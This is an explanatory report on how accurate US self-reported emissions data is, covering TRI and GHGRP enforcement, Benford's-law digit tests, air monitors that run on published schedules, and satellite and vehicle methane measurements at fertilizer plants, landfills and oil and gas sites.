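In January 2025, EPA adopted a faster procedure for minor violations by HFC importers. *Expedited Settlement Agreement Pilot* (Kelley, 2025) sets fixed penalties for greenhouse gas reporting violations: $15,000 for a missing annual report, $10,000 for a late, incomplete or inaccurate report, and $5,000 for failing to keep records. Kelley, who directed EPA's civil enforcement office, approved the pilot for at least two years unless EPA withdraws it.

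A company has 20 business days to accept the offer and can't negotiate the amount. It must first file or correct the report, and it must not have had a similar violation in the past five years. The economic benefit can't exceed $5,000, and the total penalty normally can't exceed $50,000, or $100,000 with a senior official's approval. EPA won't make the offer if it suspects a crime.

EPA would charge $50,000 for five reports like Artsen's if it treated them as late, or $75,000 if it treated them as missing. Artsen paid $247,601. The discount is large, but it lets EPA close small cases without months of negotiation, and if EPA can handle more cases, more companies may expect to get caught.

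The pilot covers importers and other suppliers of industrial greenhouse gases, but not power plants, refineries or the boiler plant. The repeal EPA proposed in September 2025 would end GHGRP reporting for HFC suppliers too, although importers would still have to file quarterly reports under the allowance system.

### Why EPA rarely punishes false TRI figures

When the EPA penalizes a company over the TRI, it is almost always for failing to report, according to ProPublica. The EPA's regional offices often settle such cases for tens of thousands of dollars. The agency rarely penalizes companies for reporting the wrong amount, even though such errors are evidently common.

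A failure to file is fairly easy to prove. Payroll and purchase records usually show that a plant had to file, and EPA's database shows that no form arrived.

A wrong amount is much harder to prove because the law accepts an estimate unless EPA can show that it was unreasonable. If EPA challenged the furniture factory that based its toluene figure on an emission factor, the company's expert could point out that the factor was published. Even a measurement taken today might not help, since the factory could have been running differently in the year of the report.

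Some errors would be easier to prove, such as Boeing's chromium figure, which counted purchases as releases and would be hard to defend as a reasonable estimate. EPA apparently didn't pursue it. Several former regulators told ProPublica that proving a wrong amount would not be worth the enormous effort, because EPA doesn't typically use the TRI for enforcement.

EPA prescribes the equations for GHGRP figures, which should make them easier to challenge, but the Artsen, Harp, IGas and Oldach cases were all about missing or late reports. When a GHGRP figure is wrong, EPA usually queries it and gives the company 45 days to correct it, and most companies presumably do.

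EPCRA also lets private citizens sue a company that hasn't filed its TRI forms, if they give 60 days' notice first. The Supreme Court greatly weakened this power in *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998). A Chicago steel company had filed nothing for years but submitted all its overdue forms after an environmental group gave notice. The court ruled that the group couldn't sue over violations that were entirely past, partly because any penalty would go to the Treasury rather than the group. So a company can usually defeat such a suit by filing as soon as the notice arrives.

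### Reduced penalties for self-disclosure

Under an audit policy that dates from 1995, EPA reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations. An EPA penalty usually has two parts: one takes back whatever the company saved by breaking the rule, and the other reflects how serious the violation was. EPA waives the second part entirely if the company meets nine conditions. Among other things, the company must find the violation through an audit or a similar internal system, disclose it in writing within 21 days, and normally correct it within 60. It must also come forward before EPA or an outsider would have found the problem, and it can't have had the same violation at the same site in the past three years.

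A company that finds the violation by chance but meets the other conditions gets a 75 percent reduction. In either case, the EPA generally won't recommend prosecuting the company.

The policy suits missing forms well. The consultant who failed to notice that a plastics plant now used enough toluene to require a form might discover the mistake two years later. EPA would probably never find it. If the company discloses it, the penalty could fall to zero, since skipping one form saves very little money. To qualify, the company has to tell EPA about the violation, not just submit the overdue form.

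Correcting a wrong TRI figure is simpler. A company can submit a revised form at any time, including for past years, without admitting a violation. It gives a general reason on the form, such as new monitoring data or a recalculation, but doesn't have to send the calculation. Easy revisions encourage honest companies to fix their mistakes, but they also allow a company to lower an old figure that has become embarrassing.

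### The ethylene oxide revisions

Companies use ethylene oxide, a gas, to sterilize medical equipment and make other chemicals. In December 2016, EPA concluded that its cancer risk was about 30 times as high as previously thought. Estimated risk depends on a chemical's potency as well as the amount released, so a plant's estimated risk to its neighbors could rise about thirtyfold without any change in its emissions.

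Several facilities then revised the ethylene oxide figures they had reported to the TRI. Sharon Lerner of *The Intercept*, whose findings ProPublica recounts, wrote that a huge part of the country's ethylene oxide problem disappeared, "or at least the public record of it ..."

Suppose a sterilization plant had reported 3,000 pounds a year and now revises this to 300. The revision may be honest. When the chemical seemed less dangerous, an engineer might have used a crude, deliberately high estimate because nobody cared much about the result. After 2016 the company had a good reason to pay for stack tests, which might have shown that the true figure was 300. But the company might instead have tried several methods and reported the lowest result, and the revised form would look the same.

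To tell them apart, the EPA would need the old and new calculations and the data behind each. New measurements would support the revision if the plant hadn't installed better pollution controls since the year being revised. A switch from one published emission factor to another would be much weaker evidence. Air monitoring near the plant could also help, though it can't measure what the plant released years earlier.

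Even if every revision is honest, the inventory can become less accurate when only companies with alarming figures recheck them. Suppose 100 plants each release 1,000 pounds. Sixty report this correctly, 20 report 2,000 pounds and 20 report 500, for a total of 110,000 pounds, which is 10 percent too high. Journalists publish a list of the worst polluters, and the 20 plants that overreported correct their forms. The total falls to 90,000 pounds, which is 10 percent too low, because nobody has asked the 20 plants that underreported to recheck their figures.

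ProPublica's survey of high-risk facilities could have had this effect. After ProPublica published its map, three more facilities told the newsroom they were revising their figures downward. ProPublica acknowledges that it is far easier to get corrections from companies that overreported than from those that underreported. Scott Throwe, a former senior member of EPA's enforcement staff, suggested that the agency reconsider how often facilities can change their forms. A limit on revisions would also block honest corrections, so requiring facilities to submit the calculation behind each large revision seems better.

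### Weighing the penalty against the gain

A simple model of deterrence multiplies the penalty by the chance of getting caught. If the result is larger than what the company gains from the violation, the company can expect to lose money by breaking the rule.

EPA estimated that Artsen gained at most $5,000, and its penalty was $247,601. Reporting was therefore the cheaper choice if Artsen's chance of getting caught over the five years was at least about 2 percent ($5,000 divided by $247,601). With an expedited penalty of $75,000, the chance would have to be nearly 7 percent. Either chance of detection seems achievable for an importer whose shipments all pass through customs.

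The expected penalty is a much weaker deterrent to the boiler manager's false entry. With 100 site visits a year, EPA would reach about 1.25 percent of GHGRP reporters. Even if every inspector caught the false entry and the company paid about $49,500, as Artsen did per report, the expected penalty would be only about $620 a year. Looking cleaner than a competitor could easily be worth more than that. In the EU's trading system, the same entry would save the company more than 150,000 euros a year, so a $49,500 penalty wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain.

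The model leaves out factors such as prison, legal fees and the embarrassment of a public settlement, which probably deter many managers from lying even when the expected fine is tiny. But no penalty can deter a company that doesn't know it has to report, and a small importer may never have heard of the GHGRP. Publicizing a few enforcement cases in its industry might do more than raising the maximum fine.

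## How accurate the toxic release data proved to be

Nobody has measured the accuracy of the whole Toxics Release Inventory, so researchers have tested it indirectly. They have compared reported releases with air monitor readings, looked for suspicious patterns in the digits of the reported figures, and examined which plants are missing from the data. These tests can catch some errors that EPA's site surveys could not, because the surveyors mostly redid the plants' own estimates.

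### Reported declines and air monitors

The releases that companies reported to the TRI fell by 48 percent during the 1990s. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, tested whether the air had become cleaner to match. For 12 air pollutants, they compared readings from more than 5,000 EPA monitoring stations with the releases reported by plants within 50 kilometers of a station, according to Long, Stretesky and colleagues (2023) in *Validity and Self-Reported Data*.

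De Marchi and Hamilton found that large drops in reported emissions did not always come with similar drops in measured concentrations. This is reason to suspect that companies underreported, but it doesn't prove it. A circle with a radius of 50 kilometers is larger than Delaware, and a monitor inside it also picks up pollution from traffic, small businesses and plants that don't have to report. Suppose the reporting plants account for 20 percent of a chemical in the air at one monitor. If they really cut their emissions in half, the monitor's readings would fall by only 10 percent, and a change in the weather could hide that.

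De Marchi and Hamilton therefore added a second test, which looks at the reported numbers themselves.

### Benford's law

In many large sets of numbers, more of them begin with 1 than with any other digit, and very few begin with 9. Benford's law, named after the physicist Frank Benford, gives the expected share of numbers that begin with each digit *d*:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
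|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |

Steady growth shows why low first digits are more common. If a plant's releases start at 100 pounds and grow by 10 percent a year, the figure begins with 1 for more than seven years, until it reaches 200 pounds. It later begins with 9 for only about a year, as releases grow from 900 to 1,000 pounds. The law works best for data that range over several powers of ten, as chemical releases do. It fails for data such as adult heights in centimeters, nearly all of which begin with 1.

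People who invent numbers tend to use the digits 1 to 9 too evenly as first digits, so auditors use Benford's law to look for fraud. De Marchi and Hamilton first checked whether the law applied to readings from air pollution monitors. Where the share of readings fell steadily from first digit 1 to first digit 9, they expected the companies' figures to follow a similar pattern. The figures for lead and nitric acid did not. According to Long and colleagues, these two were considered the most dangerous of the twelve chemicals on the list, and the discrepancies for the other ten were less serious. De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not reporting accurate estimates of their lead and nitric acid emissions.

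That conclusion is about accuracy, not honesty, since an engineer's honest guess of "500 pounds" leaves the same trace as an invented figure.

Anyone who tests TRI digits also has to allow for the form itself, which can distort them. For most chemicals, a plant that releases less than 1,000 pounds may report a range instead of a figure, and EPA's database then records one value for everyone in that range: 5 pounds for 1 to 10, 250 for 11 to 499, and 750 for 500 to 999. If a tenth of the reports for some chemical used the middle range, the share of figures beginning with 2 would rise from 17.6 percent to about 26 percent, even if every plant had filled in the form correctly.

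### Lead reports after 2001

Until 2001, lead had the same reporting thresholds as most other chemicals. EPA then lowered the threshold for lead to 100 pounds, and the first reports under the new rule were due on July 1, 2002, according to *Lead Emissions Reporting Greatly Expanded* (Petersen, 2004).

In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014), Zahran, Iverson and colleagues used Benford's law to compare plants' lead reports before and after the change. They found that the reports, which covered both emissions and lead shipped elsewhere as waste, had become significantly more accurate.

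This surprised Zahran and colleagues, because the simple model of deterrence predicts the opposite. The rule came with stricter demands to reduce lead pollution, which gave companies more to gain from reporting a low figure. Meanwhile, the chance of an audit and the expected penalty for misreporting had apparently both fallen. They suggest that companies invested in better internal systems to meet the rule's requirements, and that growing public awareness of lead's dangers may also have made companies more careful.

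If that is right, the bad lead figures of the 1990s probably came from carelessness more often than dishonesty. Better record-keeping can replace guesses with accurate figures, but a manager who was already lying about lead would have had more reason to keep lying after 2001.

Either of two changes could have made the lead data fit Benford's law better without making any plant's estimate more accurate. The lower threshold brought in many small users of lead, so unless a comparison is limited to plants that reported in both periods, it compares different groups. EPA also stopped letting plants report most lead releases as ranges, which removed a source of artificial 5s, 2s and 7s.

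### A clean result for all chemicals together

Osiecki, Hussaini and colleagues (2024) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law*. To find out whether emergency planners could rely on the TRI to estimate the risk of chemical spills during floods, they tested the total pounds reported by each of 7,684 facilities in areas with declared flood disasters. The totals ranged from 1 pound to more than 885 million.

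Osiecki and colleagues measured the fit by the mean absolute deviation, the average gap between the observed and expected share of each digit. For the first digit it was 0.00345, or about a third of a percentage point. Forensic accountants generally treat anything below 0.006 as close conformity. The second digits and the first two digits taken together also fit well. The researchers found no sign of widespread errors or manipulation, but added that their study does not confirm the reliability of any individual figure.

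This is consistent with the earlier findings on lead, because Osiecki and colleagues combined all the chemicals at each facility. Suppose a plant reports 200,000 pounds of methanol and 90 pounds of lead, for a total of 200,090. If it really released 450 pounds of lead, its lead figure is wrong by a factor of five, but the correct total, 200,450, still begins with 20. Combining numbers from many sources also tends to produce Benford's pattern by itself, so a good fit for the pooled totals is weak evidence that each source is reliable.

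The test also would not detect a modest amount of fraud. If 1 percent of the facilities, about 77, invented their totals and used all nine first digits equally often, the share of totals beginning with 1 would fall only from 30.1 to 29.9 percent.

A digit test can't detect an error that everyone shares, and this is its most serious limitation. If a set of numbers follows Benford's law, it will still follow it after every number is multiplied by the same amount. An industry in which every plant reported a fifth of its true emissions would therefore pass as easily as one in which every plant reported accurately. Researchers have to measure the pollution to find that kind of error.

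### Refineries and chemical plants

Texas regulators trying to explain Houston's smog measured several hydrocarbons in the air, compared the amounts with what industry had reported, and traced the excess to its likely sources. To correct the reported figures, they calculated adjustment factors of 5.6 for the hydrocarbons that form smog fastest, such as ethylene and butadiene, and 4.8 for several dozen others, including benzene.

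Two environmental groups, the Environmental Integrity Project and the Galveston-Houston Association for Smog Prevention, applied these factors to the whole country in *Who's Counting?* (2004). For ten hydrocarbons, they multiplied the air releases that 817 refineries and chemical plants had reported to the TRI for 2001 by the Texas factors. The adjustment raised the national total for the ten chemicals from 272 million pounds to 606 million. The total for all toxic air releases rose by 20 percent, and Louisiana moved from ninth to second among the states.

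The groups' best-known claim is that releases of carcinogens such as benzene and butadiene were four to five times as high as reported. Their own table shows benzene at 3.5 times the reported amount and butadiene at 5.3 times. The benzene figure is below 4.8, the factor the groups used to adjust it, because they applied that factor only to plants that accounted for about two-thirds of reported benzene releases.

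These are extrapolations, and nobody measured the air around most of the 817 plants. Even within the Houston region, Texas regulators found that plants in some areas seemed to release 13 or 14 times what they reported, while in other areas the gap was only 20 to 90 percent. An average of such a wide range is weak evidence of what any one refinery in Ohio or California releases, and the groups acknowledge that the adjusted figures aren't accurate estimates for individual plants.

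The evidence that facilities underreport their emissions is stronger than the evidence for how much they underreport. Peter Daum, a leading researcher in a Houston field study, told the Center for Public Integrity that he suspected similar industries across the country had the same problem. An earlier Philadelphia study that he also worked on had similar findings. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported in 2001 that EPA investigators had found widespread underreporting of emissions from leaking valves and other equipment at refineries.

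Daum and other experts familiar with the Houston research suspected that the calculation methods EPA had authorized were at fault. *Who's Counting?* also blames these methods, pointing to flares, cooling towers and leaks, which plants seldom measured. It cites a GAO finding that large facilities based only 4 percent of their emissions figures on direct monitoring or testing. In 2006, EPA's inspector general made a similar complaint about emission factors. A refinery could therefore follow accepted practice and still report far too little benzene. Some managers may have known the factors were too low, but air measurements can't show whether they did.

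### Checking one industry at a time

Researchers can also compare a plant's reported releases with how much it produced. *Pollutant Release and Transfer Registers (PRTRs)*, a review of chemical release databases around the world, tries this on coal-fired power plants. The reviewers divided the mercury that each plant reported to the TRI by a measure of the plant's activity from a separate federal database. A plant with a result far below those of similar plants may have reported too little, or it may have better pollution controls. The reviewers call the method preliminary and note that researchers still have no standard tools for checking such data after companies file it.

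Koehler and Spengler raised doubts about another industry's data in a 2007 case study of primary aluminum smelters, *The Toxic Release Inventory: Fact or Fiction?* An industry with few plants and one basic process is easier to study, but the results may not apply to the thousands of other facilities that file TRI reports. By 2020, the United States had only seven operating primary aluminum plants (Sierra Club, 2023).

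The results of all these studies also depend on when the researchers downloaded the data, because companies can revise old reports. In November 2020, after Colorado passed a law aimed at large emitters of toxic chemicals, Phillips 66 lowered its 2017 benzene figure for a fuel terminal near Denver from 1,010 pounds to 723. The company said it had found a data-entry error. The Colorado Sun (2021) notes that once EPA accepts a revision, the earlier figure can disappear from the database. A researcher who downloads the data today may not be able to tell that the figure changed.

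EPA can also introduce errors itself. In a 2019 alert, reposted by infoDOCKET (2019), its inspector general warned that some of the TRI data EPA gave the public about chemicals released from public sewage treatment works were inaccurate. Checking the companies' reports more carefully would not have fixed these errors.

### Plants that don't file

None of the tests described so far can find a plant that never reported. EPA's surveyors in the 1990s chose plants from the list of those that had reported, so the missing forms they could find were all at plants that had filed others.

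Brehm and Hamilton (1996), in *Noncompliance in Environmental Reporting*, asked whether companies that broke the TRI's reporting rules were evading the law or didn't know about it. Evasion should be most common at companies with a lot of pollution to hide, and ignorance at small plants that release little and have no environmental staff. Using data on Minnesota facilities, Brehm and Hamilton concluded that ignorance better explained most violations.

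This fits the site surveys, which found that most plants with missing forms had simply overlooked a chemical. But researchers can study only identified violators, and a company that is deliberately hiding will try to avoid being identified. There is therefore stronger evidence that ignorance is common than that evasion is rare.

A plant can also disappear from the TRI legally. Suppose a plant uses 10,400 pounds of a solvent and releases 8,000 pounds of it. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds, just under the 10,000-pound reporting threshold, and releases 7,600. It no longer has to file, so its reported releases fall from 8,000 pounds to zero, although its actual releases fall by only 400.

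Bennear (2008) found in *What Do We Really Know?* that reporting thresholds could account for as much as 40 percent of the apparent decline in toxic releases in Massachusetts. If the same share applied to the 48 percent national decline of the 1990s, the real decline would have been about 29 percent. Massachusetts may not be typical, and 40 percent is the top of the range. But thresholds could explain some of the mismatch that de Marchi and Hamilton found between company reports and air monitors, because reported releases would have fallen faster than pollution even if every form was correct.

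Rule changes can also distort trends. When EPA lowered the reporting threshold for lead, thousands of pounds could appear in the data for the first time without any plant releasing more. *Toxic Releases and Risk Disparity* notes that many of the reductions reported in the early 1990s came from changes in paperwork. To limit such problems, the study used only hazardous air pollutants, which had stayed on the TRI list fairly consistently, and started with 1989 to avoid the errors expected in the program's first reports.

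### Which kinds of error the studies found

The evidence is uneven across the four ways a report can go wrong.

| Kind of error | Most relevant evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Missing report | Brehm and Hamilton; EPA's site surveys | Plants often don't know that they have to file |
| Mistaken calculation | EPA's site surveys; Zahran and colleagues | Large errors are common at single plants, and better record-keeping probably reduces them |
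| Method error | Texas measurements; *Who's Counting?* | Some refinery and chemical plant emissions were several times what companies reported |
| False figure | De Marchi and Hamilton | Lead and nitric acid figures looked suspicious, but the cause is unknown |

Bennear's threshold effect doesn't belong in the table, because a plant that stops filing when it falls below the threshold has done nothing wrong. The error is in reading the resulting change in the reported total as a change in pollution.

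Method errors probably distort national totals the most, because they don't cancel out the way independent mistakes do. But for someone who lives beside a single plant, a misplaced decimal point can matter just as much as a method error.

No study has established how often companies knowingly report false figures. Doing so would require evidence of what the people who prepared the reports knew, which air monitors and digit tests don't provide.

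### Monitors that run on a published schedule

De Marchi and Hamilton checked the companies' reports against data from EPA's air monitors. This check is reliable only if the air around a monitor is the same on the days it runs as on the days it doesn't. EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) suggests that the air often differs, at least for fine particles.

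State and local agencies run the monitors, which EPA uses to decide whether an area meets national air quality standards. Some monitors run every day, while others sample every third, sixth or twelfth day because a technician has to collect the filter in person. For years, EPA published the sampling calendar on its website, so a plant manager could look up which days the local monitor would be off.

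The inspector general's staff compared fine-particle pollution on days when a monitor was on with days when it was off. They used daily estimates for every square kilometer, based on satellite data, weather and monitor readings. Across 1,187 sites from 2014 to 2020, pollution was about 9 percent higher on the off days at sites that sampled every third day. It was about 4 percent higher at sites meant to run daily, where monitors are off mainly because of maintenance or faults. The results for sites that sampled every sixth day were inconclusive.

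The staff then tested 877 sites individually. Pollution was significantly worse on off days at 151 of the 423 sites with intermittent schedules (35.7 percent), compared with 22 of the 609 daily sites (3.6 percent). Some sites changed schedule and count in both groups. Only 17 intermittent sites showed the reverse pattern. If the differences were due to chance, the two patterns should have been about equally common.

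A small gap between monitored and unmonitored days can change an area's legal status. The annual standard for fine particles is 9 micrograms per cubic meter. Suppose a monitor that runs every third day averages 8.8, and the air averages 0.6 micrograms more on the other days, which was the average gap the inspector general found. The true average is then 9.2, so the area exceeds the standard although its monitored average meets it. Of the 173 sites with worse air on unmonitored days, 31 met the standard but would have exceeded it if the gap had been included.

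The inspector general found no malicious behavior at any specific site. Plants might be shifting their dirtiest work to unmonitored days, or local agencies might be scheduling monitor maintenance for days when they expect bad air. Both would have a financial motive, because an area that fails the standard may have to impose costly pollution controls. Industry representatives told the EPA that planning production around the monitors wouldn't be economical for plants.

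EPA accepted the recommendations but disputed the findings, saying its own analyses didn't support them. It didn't share those analyses with the inspector general. The inspector general's statistics have weaknesses. The staff didn't remove wildfires and other unusual events, and their national comparison accounted only for whether a monitor was on. The estimates also draw partly on monitor readings, which are missing on the days in question, so the model itself could produce some of the gap.

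Economist Eric Zou's earlier study, *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), weakens these objections. Using satellite data from 2001 to 2013, Zou found that at sites that sampled every sixth day, pollution was 1.6 percent higher on days when the monitors were off. The gap exceeded 7 percent when a county had recently come close to the legal limit and almost vanished when the same county's air had recently been good. When an agency permanently shut down a monitor, pollution near it stopped rising on the days the monitor would have been off. Weather or wildfires would be unlikely to cause a gap that matched a monitor's schedule, and even less likely to cause one that disappeared when the monitor closed.

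These findings concern fine particles, not the chemicals in the TRI, so they don't show that de Marchi and Hamilton's readings were wrong. If plants near their monitors did shift emissions to days without monitoring, the readings would have been too low and could have matched company reports that were also too low. But de Marchi and Hamilton found that monitored pollution sometimes fell less than companies reported. That gap is harder to explain this way, because shifting more emissions to unmonitored days over time would have made the monitored decline look larger.

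EPA stopped publishing the calendar in December 2024, while the inspector general's staff were still at work, and Federal News Network's *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* reports that the agency has agreed not to resume. But if a monitor runs every third day, a plant manager who learns one sampling date can still work out the rest of the year's, unless the agency pays its technicians to collect samples on random days.

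## How reported greenhouse gas emissions compare with measurements

Outsiders can check methane reports more directly than most TRI reports. Instruments on a car, an aircraft or a satellite can detect the plume from a large methane source, and researchers can use the plume to calculate the source's emission rate. They have done this at hundreds of US sites and have usually found more methane than the official figures show. At some fertilizer plants, they found more than a hundred times as much.

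### Company reports and the national inventory

The official figures come from two datasets. The GHGRP contains what each company reported. EPA's national greenhouse gas inventory is the agency's own estimate of all human-caused emissions in the country, including those from sites too small to report.

EPA estimates methane emissions from municipal landfills by adding up their GHGRP reports and then adding 11 percent for landfills that don't report, according to *Satellite monitoring of annual US landfill methane emissions and trends* (Balasus, Jacob and colleagues, 2024). For most oil and gas production, EPA instead multiplies the number of wells by the average amount of equipment at a well and applies emission factors. Some of the data it uses for this come from a 1996 study, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Use Allegedly Flawed Studies to Estimate Methane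 Emissions* (2018).

If landfills emit much more than the inventory shows, the companies' reports are probably too low. For oil and gas sites, the same gap may come from errors in EPA's own emission factors, even if every company reported correctly.

### From a plume to an emission rate

Imagine a line on the ground across a landfill's plume, at right angles to the wind. All the methane in the plume has to cross that line, so the emission rate depends on how much extra methane is above the line and how fast the wind carries it across:

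Q = U × ∫ ΔΩ dy

Here Q is the emission rate, U is the wind speed, and ΔΩ is the extra methane above each square meter of ground, compared with the air outside the plume. The integral adds up the extra methane along the line.

Suppose the plume is 10 kilometers wide, with an average of 0.03 grams of extra methane above each square meter, and the wind blows at 3 meters a second. The landfill is emitting 3 × 0.03 × 10,000 = 900 grams a second, or about 28,000 metric tons a year. If the wind was 10 percent faster than assumed, the emissions were also 10 percent higher.

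Balasus and colleagues used this method on four large landfills in the Southeast. They rotated each day's satellite image so that the wind always blew in the same direction, combined the readings a year at a time, and calculated the emission rate along ten lines downwind. To get an error range, they repeated the calculation ten thousand times with randomly redrawn background readings, wind speeds and lines, and took the middle 95 percent of the results. For one North Carolina landfill, this gave 30,000 tons a year, plus or minus 3,000. The range accounts for scatter in the data but not for an error that affects every reading, such as a weather model that always underestimates wind speed.

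Other instruments have different limitations. A sensor on a car samples air near the ground, so researchers have to model how far the plume has spread upward. An aircraft with an imaging spectrometer, which detects methane by the infrared light the gas absorbs, can map a plume in enough detail to find a broken flare. But it usually misses sources emitting less than about 10 kilograms an hour and gas that seeps out over a wide area.

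To estimate methane emissions across a whole region, researchers often use a method called inversion. They start with an existing estimate, such as the EPA's inventory, simulate the methane concentrations it would produce, and adjust the emissions until the simulation fits the satellite readings. Where there are few good readings, the result stays close to the starting estimate.

### Ammonia fertilizer plants

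The largest gap between reported and measured emissions is in the ammonia fertilizer industry, which uses natural gas as both a fuel and a raw material. Zhou, Passow and colleagues (2019), in *Estimation of methane emissions from the U.S. ammonia fertilizer industry*, measured methane emissions from six plants in September 2016 with a Google Street View car that carried a methane analyzer. They circled each plant to confirm the source of the gas, then drove through its plume between 24 and 93 times. They did not warn the operators. They compared the results with each plant's report to the GHGRP.

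| Plant | Measured methane (metric tons a year) | Reported methane (metric tons a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdigris, Oklahoma | 2,370 ± 1,310 | 20 |
| Enid, Oklahoma | 1,740 ± 970 | 10 |
| Dodge City, Kansas | 610 ± 360 | 4 |
| Fort Dodge, Iowa | 260 ± 150 | 5 |
| Creston, Iowa | 130 ± 80 | 0.04 |
| Beatrice, Nebraska | 70 ± 50 | 4 |

Together, the six plants reported about 43 tons and appear to have emitted about 5,200, or 120 times as much. Scaling up to all 23 US plants of this kind gives an estimate of 29,000 tons a year, plus or minus 18,000, compared with 200 reported. This estimate is rough because it assumes that a few days of measurements at six plants represent a year across the industry. But even Zhou and colleagues' lowest scenario, about 2,000 tons, is ten times the reported amount.

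The plants could have followed the rules exactly and still reported these figures. Part 98 requires an ammonia plant to report the carbon dioxide from its chemical process and the emissions from burning fuel, but not gas that leaks out unburned. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the industry used about 434 trillion Btu of gas a year. Even if the plants had burned all of it, EPA's default factor of 0.001 kilograms of methane per million Btu would have given only 434 tons, so the equations, used correctly, could not have produced a figure near 29,000.

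The effect on the industry's total greenhouse gas emissions is much smaller. Its measured methane has about the same warming effect as 800,000 tons of carbon dioxide. The carbon in the gas the industry used would make about 23 million tons of carbon dioxide. A methane figure that is too low by a factor of 145 therefore makes the total only 3 or 4 percent too low.

### Landfills

Buried food, paper and yard waste give off methane as they rot, and most large landfills collect some of it through wells and pipes. Those that do must calculate their emissions in two ways. Both methods subtract the methane collected from the methane generated, and assume that bacteria in the soil cover destroy part of the rest.

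The generation-first method estimates the methane generated from the amount and age of the waste. The recovery-first method estimates it by dividing the amount of gas the landfill collected, which the landfill can meter, by an assumed collection efficiency. Nobody can measure that efficiency directly. EPA's values depend on the type of cover, from 60 percent under a thin daily layer of soil to 95 percent under a final cap.

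Suppose a landfill's wells collect 10,000 tons of methane, and the landfill assumes that this is 70 percent of what the waste generated. On that assumption, the waste generated about 14,300 tons, and the wells missed 4,300. If soil bacteria destroy a tenth of the methane the wells miss, the landfill reports emissions of about 3,900 tons. But if the wells caught only 38 percent, the waste generated about 26,300 tons, and the true emissions are about 14,700 tons, nearly four times the reported amount.

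Those percentages are averages from *Quantifying urban and landfill methane emissions in the United States* (Wang, Jacob and colleagues, 2025), which used satellite data to estimate emissions from 53 landfills in and around 12 large cities. Outside Los Angeles, landfills reported an average collection efficiency of 70 percent, while the satellite data implied 38 percent. For these landfills, the recovery-first method underestimated emissions by a factor of 3.7, and the generation-first method underestimated them by 30 percent. Around Los Angeles, both methods overestimated emissions. Landfills there collected about 85 percent of their gas, and one had recently added wells, pumps and a better cover. The same equation can therefore understate emissions from a poorly run landfill and overstate them from a well-run one.

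The recovery-first method can also make emissions appear to fall when equipment breaks down. If pumps fail at the landfill in the example and it collects only 8,000 tons, its reported emissions fall from about 3,900 tons to 3,100, although more methane is escaping.

EPA lets most gas-collecting landfills report whichever of two results they believe best represents their emissions. In 2022, 570 landfills with this choice used the recovery-first method and 219 used the generation-first method, according to Balasus and colleagues. Using the generation-first method at all of these landfills would have produced a national total almost twice as high as using the recovery-first method at all of them.

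The operators of all four landfills that Balasus and colleagues studied chose the recovery-first method, and measured emissions averaged six times what they reported to the GHGRP. EPA's inventory shows national landfill methane emissions falling by 19 percent between 2005 and 2022, but Balasus and colleagues attribute the decline to operators increasingly choosing the lower of their two results. Emissions calculated with the generation-first method did not decline over the period.

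Two larger comparisons found smaller average gaps. In *Quantifying methane emissions from United States landfills* (2024), Cusworth, Duren and colleagues surveyed 250 GHGRP-reporting landfills in 18 states by air. Measured emissions averaged 2.7 times the reported amount, although only 47 percent of the landfills emitted more than they reported. The other 53 percent emitted less or had no detectable plume. The reported amounts barely predicted which landfills emitted most.

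At one southern landfill, the aircraft detected methane on every flight over about a year, coming from what seemed to be an unlit flare or a vent. If the emissions were continuous, they totaled about 12,900 tons, equivalent to 11 percent of all the landfill methane reported in the state.

*High-resolution US methane emissions* (Nesser, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) compared satellite data for 2019 with EPA's inventory and with individual landfills' reports to the GHGRP. Its estimate of total landfill emissions was 51 percent higher than the inventory's. Across 70 individual landfills, the median estimate was 77 percent above the reported amount, and among those that collected gas it was about three times the reported amount. Five landfills had reported far more than the satellite data implied. Three of them changed their calculation method the next year and reported much less, which brought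 their reports closer to the satellite estimates.

EPA partly responded in an April 2024 rule that lowered the assumed collection efficiencies by 10 percentage points. Wang and colleagues calculate that a reduction of about 30 points would be needed. In the example above, the 10-point reduction would raise reported emissions from 3,900 tons to 6,000, still far below 14,700. According to EPA's list of rule changes, most of the rule first applies to the postponed reports for 2025.

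### Rare large leaks in oil and gas

Most oil and gas research compares measurements with the national inventory. In the best-known example, *Assessment of Methane Emissions from the U.S. Oil and Gas Supply Chain*, Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues (2018) combined measurements taken at or just downwind of hundreds of facilities. They estimated that the industry emitted 13 million tons of methane in 2015, which was 2.3 percent of the gas it produced and 63 percent above the inventory figure. They checked their method against aircraft and other regional measurements in nine producing areas, and the results agreed within their error ranges.

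Alvarez and colleagues think the inventory misses releases from equipment that has failed. Old emission factors don't seem to be the main reason for the gap, because rebuilding the inventory for production sites with newer measurements of individual components changed the total by only about 10 percent. An infrared camera survey of about 8,000 production sites found large plumes at around 4 percent of them, and nine-tenths of these plumes came from hatches and vents on storage tanks. The survey did not detect emissions from the two biggest sources in EPA's inventory, gas-driven control devices and ordinary equipment leaks.

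A few very large leaks are easy to miss when EPA or an industry group measures a sample of sites to set an emission factor. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 well sites each leak 1 kilogram an hour and the other ten each leak 200. The true average is about 3 kilograms an hour. A team that measures 30 sites at random has about a 74 percent chance of missing all ten large leaks, and would then set the factor at 1 kilogram, a third of the true value. If the sample included one of the ten, its average would be 7.6 kilograms, which someone might dismiss as a fluke.

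The sample may not be random either. Researchers generally need an operator's permission to measure equipment on site, and Alvarez and colleagues suggest that companies with cleaner sites are more likely to give it. Workers may also fix problems when they know a measurement team is coming. A heavily venting tank can be too dangerous to measure up close.

Later aerial surveys, with about a million measurements of individual sites in six US oil and gas regions, support the idea that a few sites produce much of the emissions. Fewer than 2 percent of well sites in each region produced at least half of the emissions from well sites. Gas losses averaged 2.95 percent of production, roughly three times the rate in the national inventory. Average loss rates ranged from 0.75 percent in one region to 9.63 percent in another, so a single national factor would be badly wrong for many companies.

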